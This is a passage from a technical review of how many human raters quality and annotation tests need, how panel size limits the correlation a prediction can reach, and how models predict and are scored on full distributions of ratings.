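In the most practical test, Saupe and colleagues repeatedly picked a random image from KonIQ-10k, drew between 10 and 40 of its ratings, and used them to try to predict the distribution of the rest. They measured the error as the largest gap between the predicted and actual share of ratings at any of the five points on the scale.

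| Ratings drawn | Error of the fitted model | Error of the histogram | Extra ratings the histogram would need to match the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.5 points | 14.4 points | 1.4 |
| 20 | 9.0 points | 9.6 points | 2.1 |
| 30 | 7.0 points | 7.4 points | 1.8 |
| 40 | 5.8 points | 6.0 points | 1.2 |

The fitted logit-logistic model did better at every panel size, and other measures of error gave similar results. Saupe and colleagues describe the effect as "very large" by a common statistical standard, but in practice it reduces the number of raters needed from 22 to about 20. A model can smooth random bumps in a histogram, but if the 20 raters are unusually harsh, the fitted mean will also be too low.

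Hidden-scale models can also place a quantile anywhere on a continuous scale, whereas a histogram can only give it as a whole number, such as 2 for the 10% quantile. The extra detail comes from the curve the model assumes, so it is only as reliable as that curve. Saupe and colleagues recommend trying several models and keeping the one that best predicts ratings that weren't used to fit them.

### Items with two camps

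Two-number models work by ruling out unusual distribution shapes. Janowski and colleagues built the GSD so that the share of raters choosing each score changes direction at most once along the scale. The shares can rise to a peak and then fall, or fall and then rise, which puts a peak at each end. The GSD can therefore describe clip C, where half the raters choose 1 and half choose 5, but not a clip where one group chooses 2 and another chooses 4.

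Suppose half the population rates a clip 2 and half rates it 4. The mean is 3 and the variance is 1, the same as in the binomial model, so the GSD puts about 38% of raters at 3, a rating that nobody chose. The maximum entropy model and the hidden bell curve with even thresholds give almost the same answer. More ratings would not correct this, because all three models already have the correct mean and variance.

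A smaller loss can still matter. The GSD reproduces clip B exactly, with 20% of raters at each point. The panel with three 1s, two 3s, four 4s and a 5 has the same mean and variance as clip B, so the GSD gives it the same flat distribution. That distribution puts 40% of raters at good or better, when half of the panel actually chose those ratings.

On a three-point scale, such as the one for the April Fools' post, the mean and variance determine the whole distribution. The three shares must add up to 100%, so only two of them can vary independently.

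A researcher looking for contested items should look at the histograms before smoothing them, and needs enough raters that a gap in the middle is unlikely to arise by chance. For an ordinary item with binomial ratings and a mean of 3, about one in ten five-rater panels contains no 3s. With 20 raters, this would happen less than once in 10,000 panels.

*Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) reaches a similar number by experiment. It measures polarisation from the shape of the histogram and finds that the estimates improve quickly up to about 20 raters and only slightly after that. Some variability remains even with very large panels.

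### The best possible match with a panel's mean

Small panels also limit how well anyone can predict their mean. Engineers usually judge a quality-estimation program by comparing its scores with the MOS of each file. Since the MOS contains sampling error, even a perfect program would not match it exactly. Pieper and Voran calculate the best result to expect from such a program, under their assumption that votes average to a file's true quality.

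Let $Y$ be the true quality of a file, $X$ its MOS from $R$ raters, and $\bar v$ the average rating variance across files. The best possible program would know $Y$ and report it. Its error on each file is the sampling error of the MOS, which has a variance of $\sigma^2/R$. Averaging over the files gives the lowest mean squared error that any program can expect:

$$E\left[(X-Y)^2\right] = \frac{\bar v}{R}$$

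The limit on correlation takes two more steps. At every level of true quality, the sampling error averages zero, so it is uncorrelated with $Y$. The variance of the MOS across files is therefore the variance of true quality plus the error variance:

$$\text{Var}(X) = \text{Var}(Y) + \frac{\bar v}{R}$$

For the same reason, the covariance of $X$ and $Y$ is just $\text{Var}(Y)$. A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so the highest correlation that any program can expect is

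$$\rho_{\max} = \frac{\text{Var}(Y)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(X)\,\text{Var}(Y)}} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(Y)}{\text{Var}(Y) + \bar v / R}}$$

If the variance of true quality across files and the average variance of ratings within a file are both 0.8, the formula simplifies to $\sqrt{R/(R+1)}$.

| Raters per file | Highest expected correlation | Lowest expected root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
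| 4 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| 24 | 0.98 | 0.18 |

A program that correlates at 0.88 with the mean ratings of four raters has almost no room to improve on that test, but the same correlation with the means of 24 raters would leave plenty.

These ceilings hold whether or not a true quality exists, because the derivation still works if $Y$ is the mean rating in the population, even for files that divide opinion. But they apply only to predictions of the mean, so a program could reach them without being able to identify which files are contested.

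### Ceilings in real tests

Researchers can't observe true quality, but they can estimate its variance by subtracting $\bar v/R$ from the variance of the MOS values. Pieper and Voran did this for 18 tests of speech, images and video. The highest expected correlation ranged from 0.86 to 0.99, and the lowest expected root-mean-square error from 0.12 to 0.51. Applying their formulas to four of the tests gives the following results:

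| Test | Raters per file | Variance of the MOS values | Average rating variance | Highest correlation | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMHINT-QI, speech | 3.5 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| ITS2013, speech | 5.6 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| P25 2005, radio speech | 5.2 | 1.51 | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| VQEG HDTV, video | 24 | 1.33 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.15 |

ITS2013 and P25 2005 had panels of about the same size, but the P25 2005 files differed more in quality and their raters agreed more closely. A correlation of 0.87 would therefore be as good as anyone could expect on ITS2013 but mediocre on P25 2005. Comparing programs by their correlations on different tests is misleading unless the highest correlations a program could be expected to reach on those tests are similar.

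Some well-known speech collections were published with only the MOS of each file, without the rating variance. Pieper and Voran suggest either using the average variance from their 18 tests, 0.64, or calculating the variance from the binomial model. On tests where they already knew the correlation ceiling, estimates using the average were off by at most 0.05, and estimates using the binomial model by at most about 0.02. For VCC18, a collection with four votes per file, the two methods give ceilings of 0.89 and 0.85, respectively.

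The ceilings are averages, so a program can exceed one by luck on a particular test. Pieper and Voran say that no program should do so consistently on files it was not trained on. That seems too strong when the same people rate every file. Their formula counts differences in leniency between raters as noise, but a harsh panel would then lower every score equally, which does not affect a correlation.

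In the earlier example of the additive model, the ratings had a variance of 0.65, of which 0.16 came from leniency. With four raters and a true-quality variance of 0.8, the formula gives a ceiling of 0.91. If the same four people rate everything, leniency drops out and the ceiling rises to 0.93. A program trained on ratings from the same panel could also learn how harsh the panel is, and so beat the limit on squared error.

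### Choosing the number of raters

The square of the correlation ceiling is the share of the variance in MOS values that comes from real differences between items. Psychologists call this share the reliability of the mean. If a single rating has reliability $r_1$, the mean of $R$ ratings has reliability

$$r_R = \frac{R\, r_1}{1 + (R-1)\, r_1}$$

The Spearman–Brown formula lets a researcher work out the size of a panel from a small pilot. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of AI models' drawings, aims for a reliability of at least 0.75, which requires $R \ge 3(1-r_1)/r_1$, where $R$ is the number of raters and $r_1$ is the reliability of a single rating. In an existing collection of 11,075 drawings, single ratings of creativity had a reliability of 0.39, so five raters would be enough. *PainterBench* runs its own pilot on 30 drawings before fixing the number, with a maximum of 25 ratings per drawing.

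Other judgements need many more people. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) uses five-point ratings of how safe places look in photographs. Two people rating the same photograph differed by 1.17 points on average. To estimate reliability, the researchers randomly split each photograph's raters into two halves, correlated the two sets of means and corrected for each half having fewer raters than the full panel.

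A single rating had a reliability of 0.138. The highest expected correlation was 0.37 with one rating per photograph, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty. By the rule in *PainterBench*, it would take 19 raters to reach a reliability of 0.75. The photographs' true means varied much less than the ratings of any one photograph, so the photographs are hard to rank, even though the raters used the same scale as in most quality tests.

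Many projects still use five raters. *SHOE* (2026) had five people rate the similarity of each of 500 pairs of human actions from 0 to 4. The ratings of a pair had a standard deviation of 0.76, so each mean had a standard error of 0.34, which the paper describes as small enough to distinguish between items. But the standard error of a difference between two means is $0.34 \times \sqrt{2} = 0.48$, so two pairs would have to differ by about 0.94, almost a quarter of the scale, before the difference was statistically clear. Five raters were enough to show that the paper's measure correlates with human judgement across all 500 pairs, at 0.80, but not to compare most individual pairs.

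### More items or more raters per item

With a fixed budget, every extra rater for one item means fewer items. If the aim is to estimate a system's average score, more items are better. Let $N$ be the number of items, $R$ the number of raters per item, and $\tau^2$ the variance of true means across items. With different raters for each item, the variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{N} + \frac{\bar v}{NR}$$

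If the total number of ratings, $NR$, is fixed, the last term is fixed too, so only more items can reduce the sum. If both variances are 0.8, a thousand items with one rating each give a standard error of 0.04, while a hundred items with ten ratings each give 0.09.

Lin and colleagues argued that one label on each of many items is worth more than several labels on fewer, and similar views have long influenced the design of training data. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), who cite this argument in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, reach the opposite conclusion for testing. They found that for many common measures, even five to ten responses per item were too few to compare two AI models reliably, and that spending the budget on as many as 100 responses per item could give more repeatable results.

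*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to data sets in which raters choose between categories. The study simulated human raters and two models, A and B. For each item, A drew its answers from the same distribution as the human raters, while B drew from a distribution mixed with random noise, so a reliable test should find that A is better. The simulations varied the total number of ratings from 100 to 50,000 and the number per item from 1 to 500.

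On each of five data sets, at least one measure could separate the models with no more than 1,000 ratings in total. This almost always required more than ten raters per item. Measures that compare whole distributions gained the most from larger panels.

Suppose 70% of people would call a comment offensive, while model A labels it offensive 70% of the time and model B 60% of the time. With one label from a person and one from each model, A's label differs from the person's 42% of the time and B's 46% of the time, so the models look almost equally good. With 100 labels from people and 100 from each model, A's share of "offensive" labels typically differs from the human share by about 5 points and B's by about 10. Accuracy based on the most common label would still miss this difference, since both models usually label the comment offensive. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning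 from Label Distributions* (2026), which trained models on labels from 3 to 100 raters per item, also reports that the useful number of raters depends on the measure.

These simulations treated the ratings of different items as independent. In most data sets the same people rate many items, so one harsh rater affects every item they rate. Pandita, Welty and colleagues measured this effect in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) by resampling real ratings with and without the links that shared raters create between items. DICES contains 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people all rated for safety. The toxicity data contain 107,620 comments, which raters judged in batches of 20. The table shows the smallest budget that separated the two models when the researchers randomly changed 30% of B's answers.

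| Data and method | Accuracy of the most common label | Difference between label shares |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, links ignored | 5,000 ratings, 40 per item | 1,000 ratings, 40 per item |
| DICES, links kept | 5,000 ratings, 40 per item | 1,000 ratings, 100 per item |
| Toxicity, links ignored | 500 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 9 per item |
| Toxicity, links kept | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 20 per item |

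Keeping the links meant that measuring accuracy on the toxicity data took five times as many ratings. When the researchers changed only 20% of model B's answers, comparing accuracy on DICES did not separate the models even with 50,000 ratings. Comparing label shares separated them with 2,500 ratings, using 100 people per conversation.

These numbers are a poor guide to how many items a benchmark needs. A budget of 1,000 ratings with 100 per item covers only ten conversations. That worked in the simulation because B's errors were spread at random over all the conversations. A real model may handle most topics well and fail only on, for example, medical advice or slurs in a particular dialect, and ten conversations could easily include none of these. The simulations also drew as many answers from each model as from the human raters, so part of the benefit of larger panels came from measuring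 the models more precisely. Extra answers from a model usually cost much less than extra raters, and a model that outputs its predicted distribution directly needs no repeated answers.

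## Models that predict the distribution of ratings

A model trained on rated items can predict the whole distribution of ratings for a clip or picture that nobody has rated. Researchers build such models to identify which items will divide people, and many also hope that learning the distribution will improve the predicted mean. So far it has improved predictions of the mean only a little, and models predict disagreement much less accurately than they predict the mean.

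### How a model outputs a distribution

The simplest design gives a neural network one output for each point on the scale. The network turns the item into five numbers, $z_1$ to $z_5$, and a function called softmax converts them into shares that are positive and add up to one:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

A softmax turns outputs of 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0 into shares of 7%, 18%, 50%, 18% and 7%. It can produce any shape, including two separate peaks.

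A parametric model outputs only the numbers that define a curve. One version of the ORCA model, which Sedláček and colleagues built to rate AI answers about sound recordings, outputs two positive numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. These set the shape of a beta curve stretched over the scale from 1 to 5:

$$\text{mean} = 1 + \frac{4\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{16\,\alpha\beta}{(\alpha+\beta)^2(\alpha+\beta+1)}$$

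If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 2, the curve has a single hump, a mean of 3 and a variance of 0.8. If both are 0.5, the mean is still 3, but the variance is 2 and the curve rises towards both ends. No choice of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ gives one peak at 2 and another at 4. Other models output the mean and variance of a Gaussian (a bell curve), which has only one peak and gives some probability to ratings outside the scale.

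It is also possible to predict each rater separately and then pool the predictions. If $p_{ik}$ is the predicted probability that rater $i$ chooses point $k$, the pooled distribution for $n$ raters is

$$q_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_{ik}$$

If half the raters are almost certain to choose 2 and the other half almost certain to choose 4, pooling reproduces the two camps.

### What each training loss rewards

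During training, a formula called a loss measures how badly a prediction misses its target, and the network adjusts itself to reduce the loss. Let $f_k$ be the share of the panel that chose point $k$. The most common loss for a softmax is cross-entropy:

$$-\sum_{k} f_k \ln q_k$$

Cross-entropy loss is lower when a model gives high probability to the ratings people chose. If the model cannot distinguish several items, the loss is lowest when the model predicts the average of their histograms, so it can learn a realistic distribution even if only a few people rated each item. Some researchers instead use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which differs from cross-entropy only by an amount fixed by the target, so it trains the model in the same way.

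Neither loss accounts for the order of the scale. Cumulative cross-entropy does this by replacing the five-way choice with four yes-or-no questions (is the rating above 1, above 2, above 3, above 4?) and adding up the cross-entropy for each. Earth mover's loss adds up the gaps between the predicted and observed shares of ratings at or below each point, and its squared version squares the gaps before adding them.

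Suppose everyone rates a clip 4, and two models each assign a 60% probability to that rating. One model assigns the remaining 40% to a rating of 5, and the other assigns it to a rating of 1.

| Loss | Remaining 40% on 5 | Remaining 40% on 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Cumulative cross-entropy | 0.51 | 1.53 |
| Earth mover's | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| Squared earth mover's | 0.16 | 0.48 |

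Plain earth mover's loss can skew predictions when panels are small, because it is lowest at the median of the observed shares rather than their average. Suppose 30% of people would rate each of many similar clips 5 and the rest would rate them 4. With five raters per clip, the median share of 5s is 20%, so the loss pushes the model towards predicting 20%. Squared earth mover's loss is lowest at the average, which is 30%.

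Models that output a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ usually minimise

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\ln \sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}\right]$$

where $y$ is the target. A larger variance makes the second term smaller but the first term larger. The two balance when $\sigma^2$ equals the average squared miss, so what the variance means depends on what $y$ is. If $y$ is one person's rating, the model learns the spread of opinions. If $y$ is a panel's mean, it learns how far that mean is likely to be from the prediction.

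### Early models for images and speech

For *NIMA*, Talebi and Milanfar (2017) took networks already trained to recognise objects in photographs, replaced the last layer with ten outputs and a softmax, and trained the result with a squared earth mover's loss. Their main data set, AVA, has about 255,000 photographs from online contests. Each has about 200 ratings from 1 to 10, enough for its histogram to be a good estimate of the rating distribution. Even so, the model predicted the standard deviations far less well than the means.

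Talebi and Milanfar had only a mean and a standard deviation per image for two of their other data sets, so they estimated the distributions by maximum entropy. In one of these, TID2013, the standard deviations seem too small to describe disagreement between viewers. Scores in TID2013 come from nine pairwise comparisons, and an image gets one point for each win. One lightly compressed image has a mean of 5.73 and a standard deviation of 0.15, but whole-number scores with that mean must have a standard deviation of at least 0.44. The published standard deviations are probably standard errors, in which case a model trained on them learns little about how much viewers disagreed.

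In *Predicting score distribution to improve non-intrusive speech quality estimation*, Faridee and Gamper (2022) trained a small network on about 420,000 speech clips cleaned by 320 versions of noise-removal software. Three-quarters of the clips had five ratings. They tried several ways of using the individual ratings, including a softmax over the five scale points and a network with five outputs, one for each of five imaginary raters. The real raters changed from clip to clip, so the outputs could not be matched to particular people, and they trained the network by comparing the mean and standard deviation of the five outputs with those of the clip's actual ratings.

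The softmax models predicted the share of 3s less well than the shares of other ratings. When Faridee and Gamper averaged the shares over the clips from each version of the software, the predicted and actual shares of 3s had a rank correlation of 0.55 to 0.68, compared with more than 0.91 for every other rating. One likely reason is that, as quality improves, the share of 1s falls steadily and the share of 5s rises, but the share of 3s rises and then falls.

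In *DeePMOS* (2023), Liang, Cumlin and colleagues trained a speech model that outputs a Gaussian. Its target is the average of each clip's ratings, with at most four ratings per clip, so its variance describes uncertainty about the MOS rather than disagreement between raters. With large panels, a model like this could output a narrow Gaussian centred on 3 for clip C, which would not show that the raters were split.

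Liang and colleagues compared DeePMOS's predictions with a single bell curve fitted to all the MOS values. The median likelihood of the observed MOS was higher under DeePMOS (0.43 against 0.34), but the lower-quartile likelihood was lower (0.16 against 0.21), which suggests that the predicted distributions are sometimes too narrow.

### Image models built on language models

More recent image-quality models start from multimodal language models, which take in pictures as well as text. A language model produces text by giving every possible next word a probability, so it already contains a softmax. An earlier model, Q-Align, learned to complete a sentence about an image's quality with "bad", "poor", "fair", "good" or "excellent", and calculated a score from the five words' probabilities. For training, each image's MOS was converted into one of the five words, according to which fifth of the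 scale it fell in.

Converting a mean opinion score (MOS) to a single word loses a lot of information. An image with a MOS of 2.74 and another with 3.38 both become "fair", while one with 3.49 becomes "good". *Teaching Large Language Models to Regress Accurate Image Quality Scores* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single word with a soft label, which spreads probability over all five rating words. Its model is called DeQA-Score.

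The label comes from a bell curve with the panel's mean and standard deviation, where each rating's share is the area within half a point of it. For a mean of 4.30 and a standard deviation of 0.69, this gives about 12% for "fair", 49% for "good" and 34% for "excellent". Another 4% of the curve lies above 5.5, so the shares are adjusted to add up to 100% while keeping the mean at 4.30. The model then learns to match these shares when it predicts the quality word in the sentence.

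The predicted spread also helps with training on several data sets at once. A score of 3.5 may stand for different quality in different tests, so You and colleagues also train the model to predict which of two images from the same test is better. They assume independent bell curves for images A and B, which gives

$$P(A > B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

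where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

DeQA-Score's predicted distributions were closer to the human ones than Q-Align's on all five data sets tested. On photographs from KonIQ-10k, the average Wasserstein distance from the human distributions was 0.19 for DeQA-Score and 0.61 for Q-Align. Q-Align is a weak baseline, though, because its training labels contained no information about spread and it tends to put nearly all its probability on one word. A stronger baseline would give each image the spread that the SOS hypothesis predicts from its mean. The human distributions in this comparison are themselves bell curves, so the result also doesn't show whether DeQA-Score can predict when raters will split into two groups. If ratings were evenly split between 2 and 4, its training label would make "fair" (3) the most likely rating, at about 38%, although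 nobody chose it.

### Effect on predictions of the mean

The clearest way to test whether training on the distribution improves the predicted mean is to train the same network on the same items with and without it. Faridee and Gamper, You and colleagues, and Sedláček and colleagues all did this. The table shows the rank correlation between the predicted and actual mean ratings. The results for You and colleagues leave out the extra training on pairs of images.

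| Test | Without the distribution | With the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Faridee and Gamper, softmax with cross-entropy | 0.764 | 0.762 |
| Faridee and Gamper, five imaginary raters | 0.764 | 0.774 |
| You and colleagues, KonIQ-10k photographs | 0.938 | 0.943 |
| You and colleagues, LIVE-Wild photographs | 0.883 | 0.879 |
| You and colleagues, PIPAL processed images | 0.420 | 0.472 |
| ORCA softmax, familiar benchmarks | 0.912 | 0.912 |
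| ORCA softmax, new benchmark | 0.849 | 0.845 |

Faridee and Gamper's best model improved the correlation by 0.01 and cut the typical error from 0.479 to 0.464 points. This small gain may have little to do with modelling disagreement. A network that predicted the median alongside the mean reached a correlation of 0.770, although the median contains little information about spread.

One of their methods made the results much worse. It gave clips more weight in training when raters agreed, by dividing each clip's weight by the standard deviation of its ratings plus a small constant. With the suggested constant of 0.001, a clip that all five raters scored the same counts about a thousand times as much as one with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation fell to 0.711, as one might expect, since agreement among five raters is weak evidence that others would agree too.

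In experiments by Zhiyuan You and colleagues, the soft label improved rank correlation over the single word by about 0.01 on average across eight data sets. Most of that gain came from PIPAL, whose images differ greatly from the training data. The soft label was slightly worse on two of the eight, although the paper reports that it beats the single word on every data set.

The soft label adds the spread, but it also gives the model an accurate mean, whereas the single word is off by about 0.3 of a point on average. The better predictions may therefore come entirely from the more accurate mean. A fairer control would use a label that contains only the mean, so that a MOS of 3.4 becomes 60% "fair" and 40% "good".

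Other evidence suggests that the form of the output matters even when the data contain no disagreement. *Squared Earth Mover's Distance-based Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks* (2016) used photographs with one beauty score each and sorted the scores into ten bins. A model trained with a squared earth mover's loss to predict a distribution over the bins ranked the photographs better than ordinary regression. It also beat the same kind of model trained with cross-entropy.

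ORCA provides the best-controlled comparison. Sedláček and colleagues started from the same language model, trained it on the same data and changed only the final output. One version learned only the mean, one used a softmax over the five ratings (called multinomial in the paper) and one used the beta curve. The beta version scored 0.909 on familiar benchmarks, almost the same as the others, but fell to 0.828 on the new benchmark. The height of the beta curve is usually zero or infinite at ratings of exactly 1 or 5, which may have hurt this version. The difference between the mean-only and softmax versions is no larger than the variation between training runs.

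Comparisons between models of different design are less informative. Talebi and Milanfar report that learning the distribution improved their predicted means, but the systems they compared against also used different networks. Liang and colleagues' model had a rank correlation of 0.628 for individual clips, while three models that predict only a single score had correlations ranging from 0.619 to 0.644.

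The better argument for a softmax is that it also estimates disagreement between raters, with almost no drawback. The individual ratings already exist, and the predicted mean is about as accurate as that of a model trained to predict only the mean.

### Predicting how much raters will disagree

ORCA's estimates of disagreement are useful, but their accuracy varies. For the answer that left out the tuba, the model predicted a mean of 4.0 and a variance of 0.4, while the human ratings had a mean of 3.4 and a variance of 0.3. For the answer about the clown, it predicted a mean of 2.6 and a variance of 1.7, while the human ratings had a mean of 3.0 and a variance of 2.7. Sedláček and colleagues also tested ORCA on answers from eight AI systems that were absent from its training data, using only answers with at least three ratings. The correlation between predicted and observed variance ranged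 from 0.22 to 0.74 across the systems and was statistically significant for seven of them.

ORCA also predicts more disagreement for questions that raters had flagged as faulty, with a median predicted variance of 0.59, compared with 0.38 for the rest. Benchmark builders could therefore use the model to find questions that need checking, but a high prediction alone isn't enough to determine whether a question is faulty or is sound and people disagree about it.

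*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* tests whether a comment's text alone is enough to predict how much raters disagree about it. The researchers fed sentence representations from a small language model into a network, which they trained with various losses. They also trained one version to predict the variance directly and another on only a yes-or-no version of the ratings. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and observed variance.

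| | Offensive language | Hate speech | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 35,800 | 5,990 | 106,000 |
| Average ratings per item | 4 | 11 | 5 |
| Points on the scale | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Yes-or-no version | 0.344 | 0.435 | 0.290 |
| Variance predicted directly | 0.389 | 0.424 | 0.308 |
| Softmax, Kullback–Leibler loss | 0.372 | 0.445 | 0.298 |
| Softmax, cumulative cross-entropy | 0.371 | 0.449 | 0.306 |
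| Softmax, earth mover's loss | 0.393 | 0.454 | 0.307 |

The losses that take the order of the scale into account improved on the one that doesn't by at most about 0.02. The version with yes-or-no ratings did only slightly worse. Much of what the models can predict about disagreement is therefore whether a comment is close to the borderline.

Correlations of 0.3 to 0.45 are low partly because the observed variances are very rough estimates. For ratings that roughly follow a bell curve, the standard error of a variance estimated from $R$ raters is $\sigma^2\sqrt{2/(R-1)}$, or about 71% of the variance with five raters. Suppose the true variances of a set of items average 1 and have a standard deviation of 0.5. Sampling error then adds 0.625 to the variance of 0.25 between items, so even perfect predictions of the true variances would be expected to have a correlation of only $\sqrt{0.25/0.875}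 = 0.53$ with the observed ones. With eleven raters the limit rises to 0.71, which may help explain why the hate speech data gave the best results.

The paper also proposes an opposition index, because variance doesn't distinguish two opposing camps from a wide scatter. It divides the scale into low, middle and high ratings:

$$\text{index} = 2 \cdot \min(P_{\text{low}}, P_{\text{high}}) \cdot (1 - P_{\text{mid}})$$

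The index is 1 when half the raters are at each end and 0 when either end is empty. The April Fools' post, with three 0s and three 2s, scores 1. The post about insulting names, with three 0s and two 2s, scores 0.8. A post would score 0.64 if 40% of raters were at each end and 20% were in the middle.

For items with an observed index close to 1, the models predicted about 0.4 on average. The researchers suggest that such items are rare in the training data, that a few careless ratings can inflate the index, and that some opposition comes from raters' beliefs and can't be predicted from the text.

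Selecting items with a high observed index also makes any model's predictions look too low. Suppose 55% of people would rate a comment low, 20% in the middle and 25% high, which gives a true index of 0.4. A panel of four will split evenly between low and high about 11% of the time, giving an observed index of 1 even though 0.4 is the correct prediction. Larger panels would be needed to show how much of the shortfall comes from the models.

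### Predicting each rater separately

Models of individual raters can use each person's past ratings, which the text or picture doesn't contain. In *Opinion Score Distribution Prediction via AI-Based Observers in Media Quality Assessment*, Tiotsop, Servetti and Masala (2024) tried this on a data set in which 187 people each rated 808 pictures with different amounts of blur, noise and compression. They trained a separate network to imitate each selected rater and averaged the networks' outputs.

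They used the additive rater model to estimate how lenient and how inconsistent each of the 187 raters was. They dropped the most inconsistent raters, then chose 45 of the rest so that harsh and lenient people were about equally represented. On two sets of new images, the pooled predictions had an average earth mover's distance of 0.16 from the human ratings, compared with 0.24 to 0.29 for NIMA and about 0.21 for another model that predicts the distribution directly.

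Using all 187 networks gave worse results than using 45, even for predicting how all 187 people rated the training images. Tiotsop and colleagues conclude that a network can learn little from very inconsistent raters. However, they chose the cut-off for inconsistency by trying several and keeping the most accurate. They do not say whether they used the test images to make this choice. If they did, the reported advantage is somewhat too large.

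The 2025 Learning with Disagreements competition, which Leonardelli and colleagues organised, compared more varied systems on four collections of text:

- **Sarcasm:** 7,036 replies in conversations, rated from 1 to 6 by a pool of 872 people.
- **Irony:** 18,778 social media replies in nine languages, labelled ironic or not by a pool of 506 people.
- **Paraphrase:** 500 pairs of questions, which the same four people rated from −5 to 5 for closeness in meaning.
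- **Inference:** the 500 pairs of statements from *VariErr NLI*, also labelled by four people.

Task A was to predict the distribution of labels for each item, and Task B was to predict each person's label. Fifteen teams took part. The baseline in the table always gives the most frequent answer from the training data. Lower scores are better, and 0 is a perfect match.

| Data | Task A baseline | Task A best | Task B baseline | Task B best |
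|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 1.170 | 0.746 | 0.239 | 0.156 |
| Irony | 0.518 | 0.422 | 0.316 | 0.289 |
| Paraphrase | 3.231 | 0.983 | 0.362 | 0.080 |
| Inference | 0.595 | 0.233 | 0.345 | 0.124 |

Task A used the Wasserstein distance for sarcasm and paraphrase and the Manhattan distance for the other two datasets, so scores are comparable only within a row. The largest improvements came on paraphrase and inference, where every system had hundreds of past labels from each of the four raters. But those two test sets had only 50 items each.

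On irony, the best system predicted an individual's label wrongly 28.9% of the time, only 2.7 percentage points better than always giving the most frequent answer. For Task A, a Manhattan distance of 0.422 means the predicted share of "ironic" labels was off by 21 points on average. Some of this error is unavoidable when panels are small. If 30% of people would call a reply ironic, the share in a random panel of five differs from 30% by 17 points on average, so even a model that predicted the population share exactly would miss the panel's share by that much.

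The three systems with the best overall results in Task A all predicted individual raters' ratings and pooled the predictions. Leonardelli and colleagues take this as a sign that understanding raters' behaviour improves predictions in general. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because the systems also differed in size, training data and much else. Two other teams each entered Task A for only one data set, one on irony and the other on inference. Both predicted the distributions without modelling individual raters, and each tied for first place on its data set.

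The pooling systems also had the identities of the people who rated each test item, so they could predict a harsher distribution for a harsh panel. They might not have this advantage outside the competition. A provider who wants to know how millions of users will react has no such list and needs a system that predicts the population's distribution. Knowing the quirks of five particular raters is of little help for that.

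### Past labels compared with demographics

*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) describes the system that won both tasks overall. For each rater, the system gives a language model the rater's demographic details, as many of their past labels as will fit (between 16 and 35 on average, depending on the data) and the new item. It then takes the probability the model assigns to each possible label. For Task A, it averages these probabilities over the item's raters, and on two data sets it also mixes in each rater's single predicted answer.

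Sorensen and Choi removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The table shows the Task A scores.

| Data | Full system | Only one past label | No demographics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 0.746 | 0.851 | 0.751 |
| Irony | 0.422 | 0.448 | 0.430 |
| Paraphrase | 1.20 | 2.27 | 1.17 |
| Inference | 0.449 | 0.484 | 0.458 |

Cutting the past labels to one made the results worse on all four data sets in both tasks, and the difference was statistically significant in seven of the eight comparisons. Removing demographics made a significant difference only on irony, where the effect was small. On the paraphrase data, the model predicted raters much better when the prompt included examples of their ratings, even though it had already trained on hundreds of labels from each of the four raters and the prompt still identified the rater.

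However, a team that fine-tuned a smaller language model found that demographics helped, especially nationality and ethnicity. The sarcasm data included only age and gender, with some values missing, so demographics were unlikely to help much there.

Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge that every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data. A rater's past labels probably already provide most of the information that age or nationality would give about their ratings, which would make demographics redundant. Demographics might be the only information available about a new user with no past labels, but the competition did not test whether demographics help in that case.

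## Measuring the distance between predicted and observed ratings

A predicted distribution almost never matches a panel's histogram exactly, so researchers need a measure of how far apart the two are. The choice of measure can determine which model ranks first. With small panels, some popular measures give a better score to a model that understates disagreement than to one that predicts the true share of each rating in the population.

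### Definitions, with clip C as a test

Let $\hat f_k$ be the share of the panel that chose point $k$, and $q_k$ the share that the model predicted. The **Manhattan distance** adds up the gaps:

$$\sum_k |\hat f_k - q_k|$$

The **Manhattan distance** adds up the absolute gaps between the predicted and observed shares of ratings at each point of the scale. It runs from 0 for a perfect match to 2 when the two distributions have no point in common. The **Euclidean distance** is the square root of the sum of the squared gaps. Without the square root, the sum is a version of the Brier score, an old measure from weather forecasting. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) calls this version the soft Brier score.

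**Cross-entropy**, the common training loss, is $-\sum_k \hat f_k \ln q_k$. The **Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence** subtracts the lowest cross-entropy that any prediction could get for that histogram, so a perfect prediction scores 0:

$$\sum_k \hat f_k \ln \frac{\hat f_k}{q_k}$$

Both are infinite if the model assigns zero probability to a rating that somebody chose. Swapping the two distributions changes the KL divergence, so researchers have to state its direction. The formula above runs from observed to predicted.

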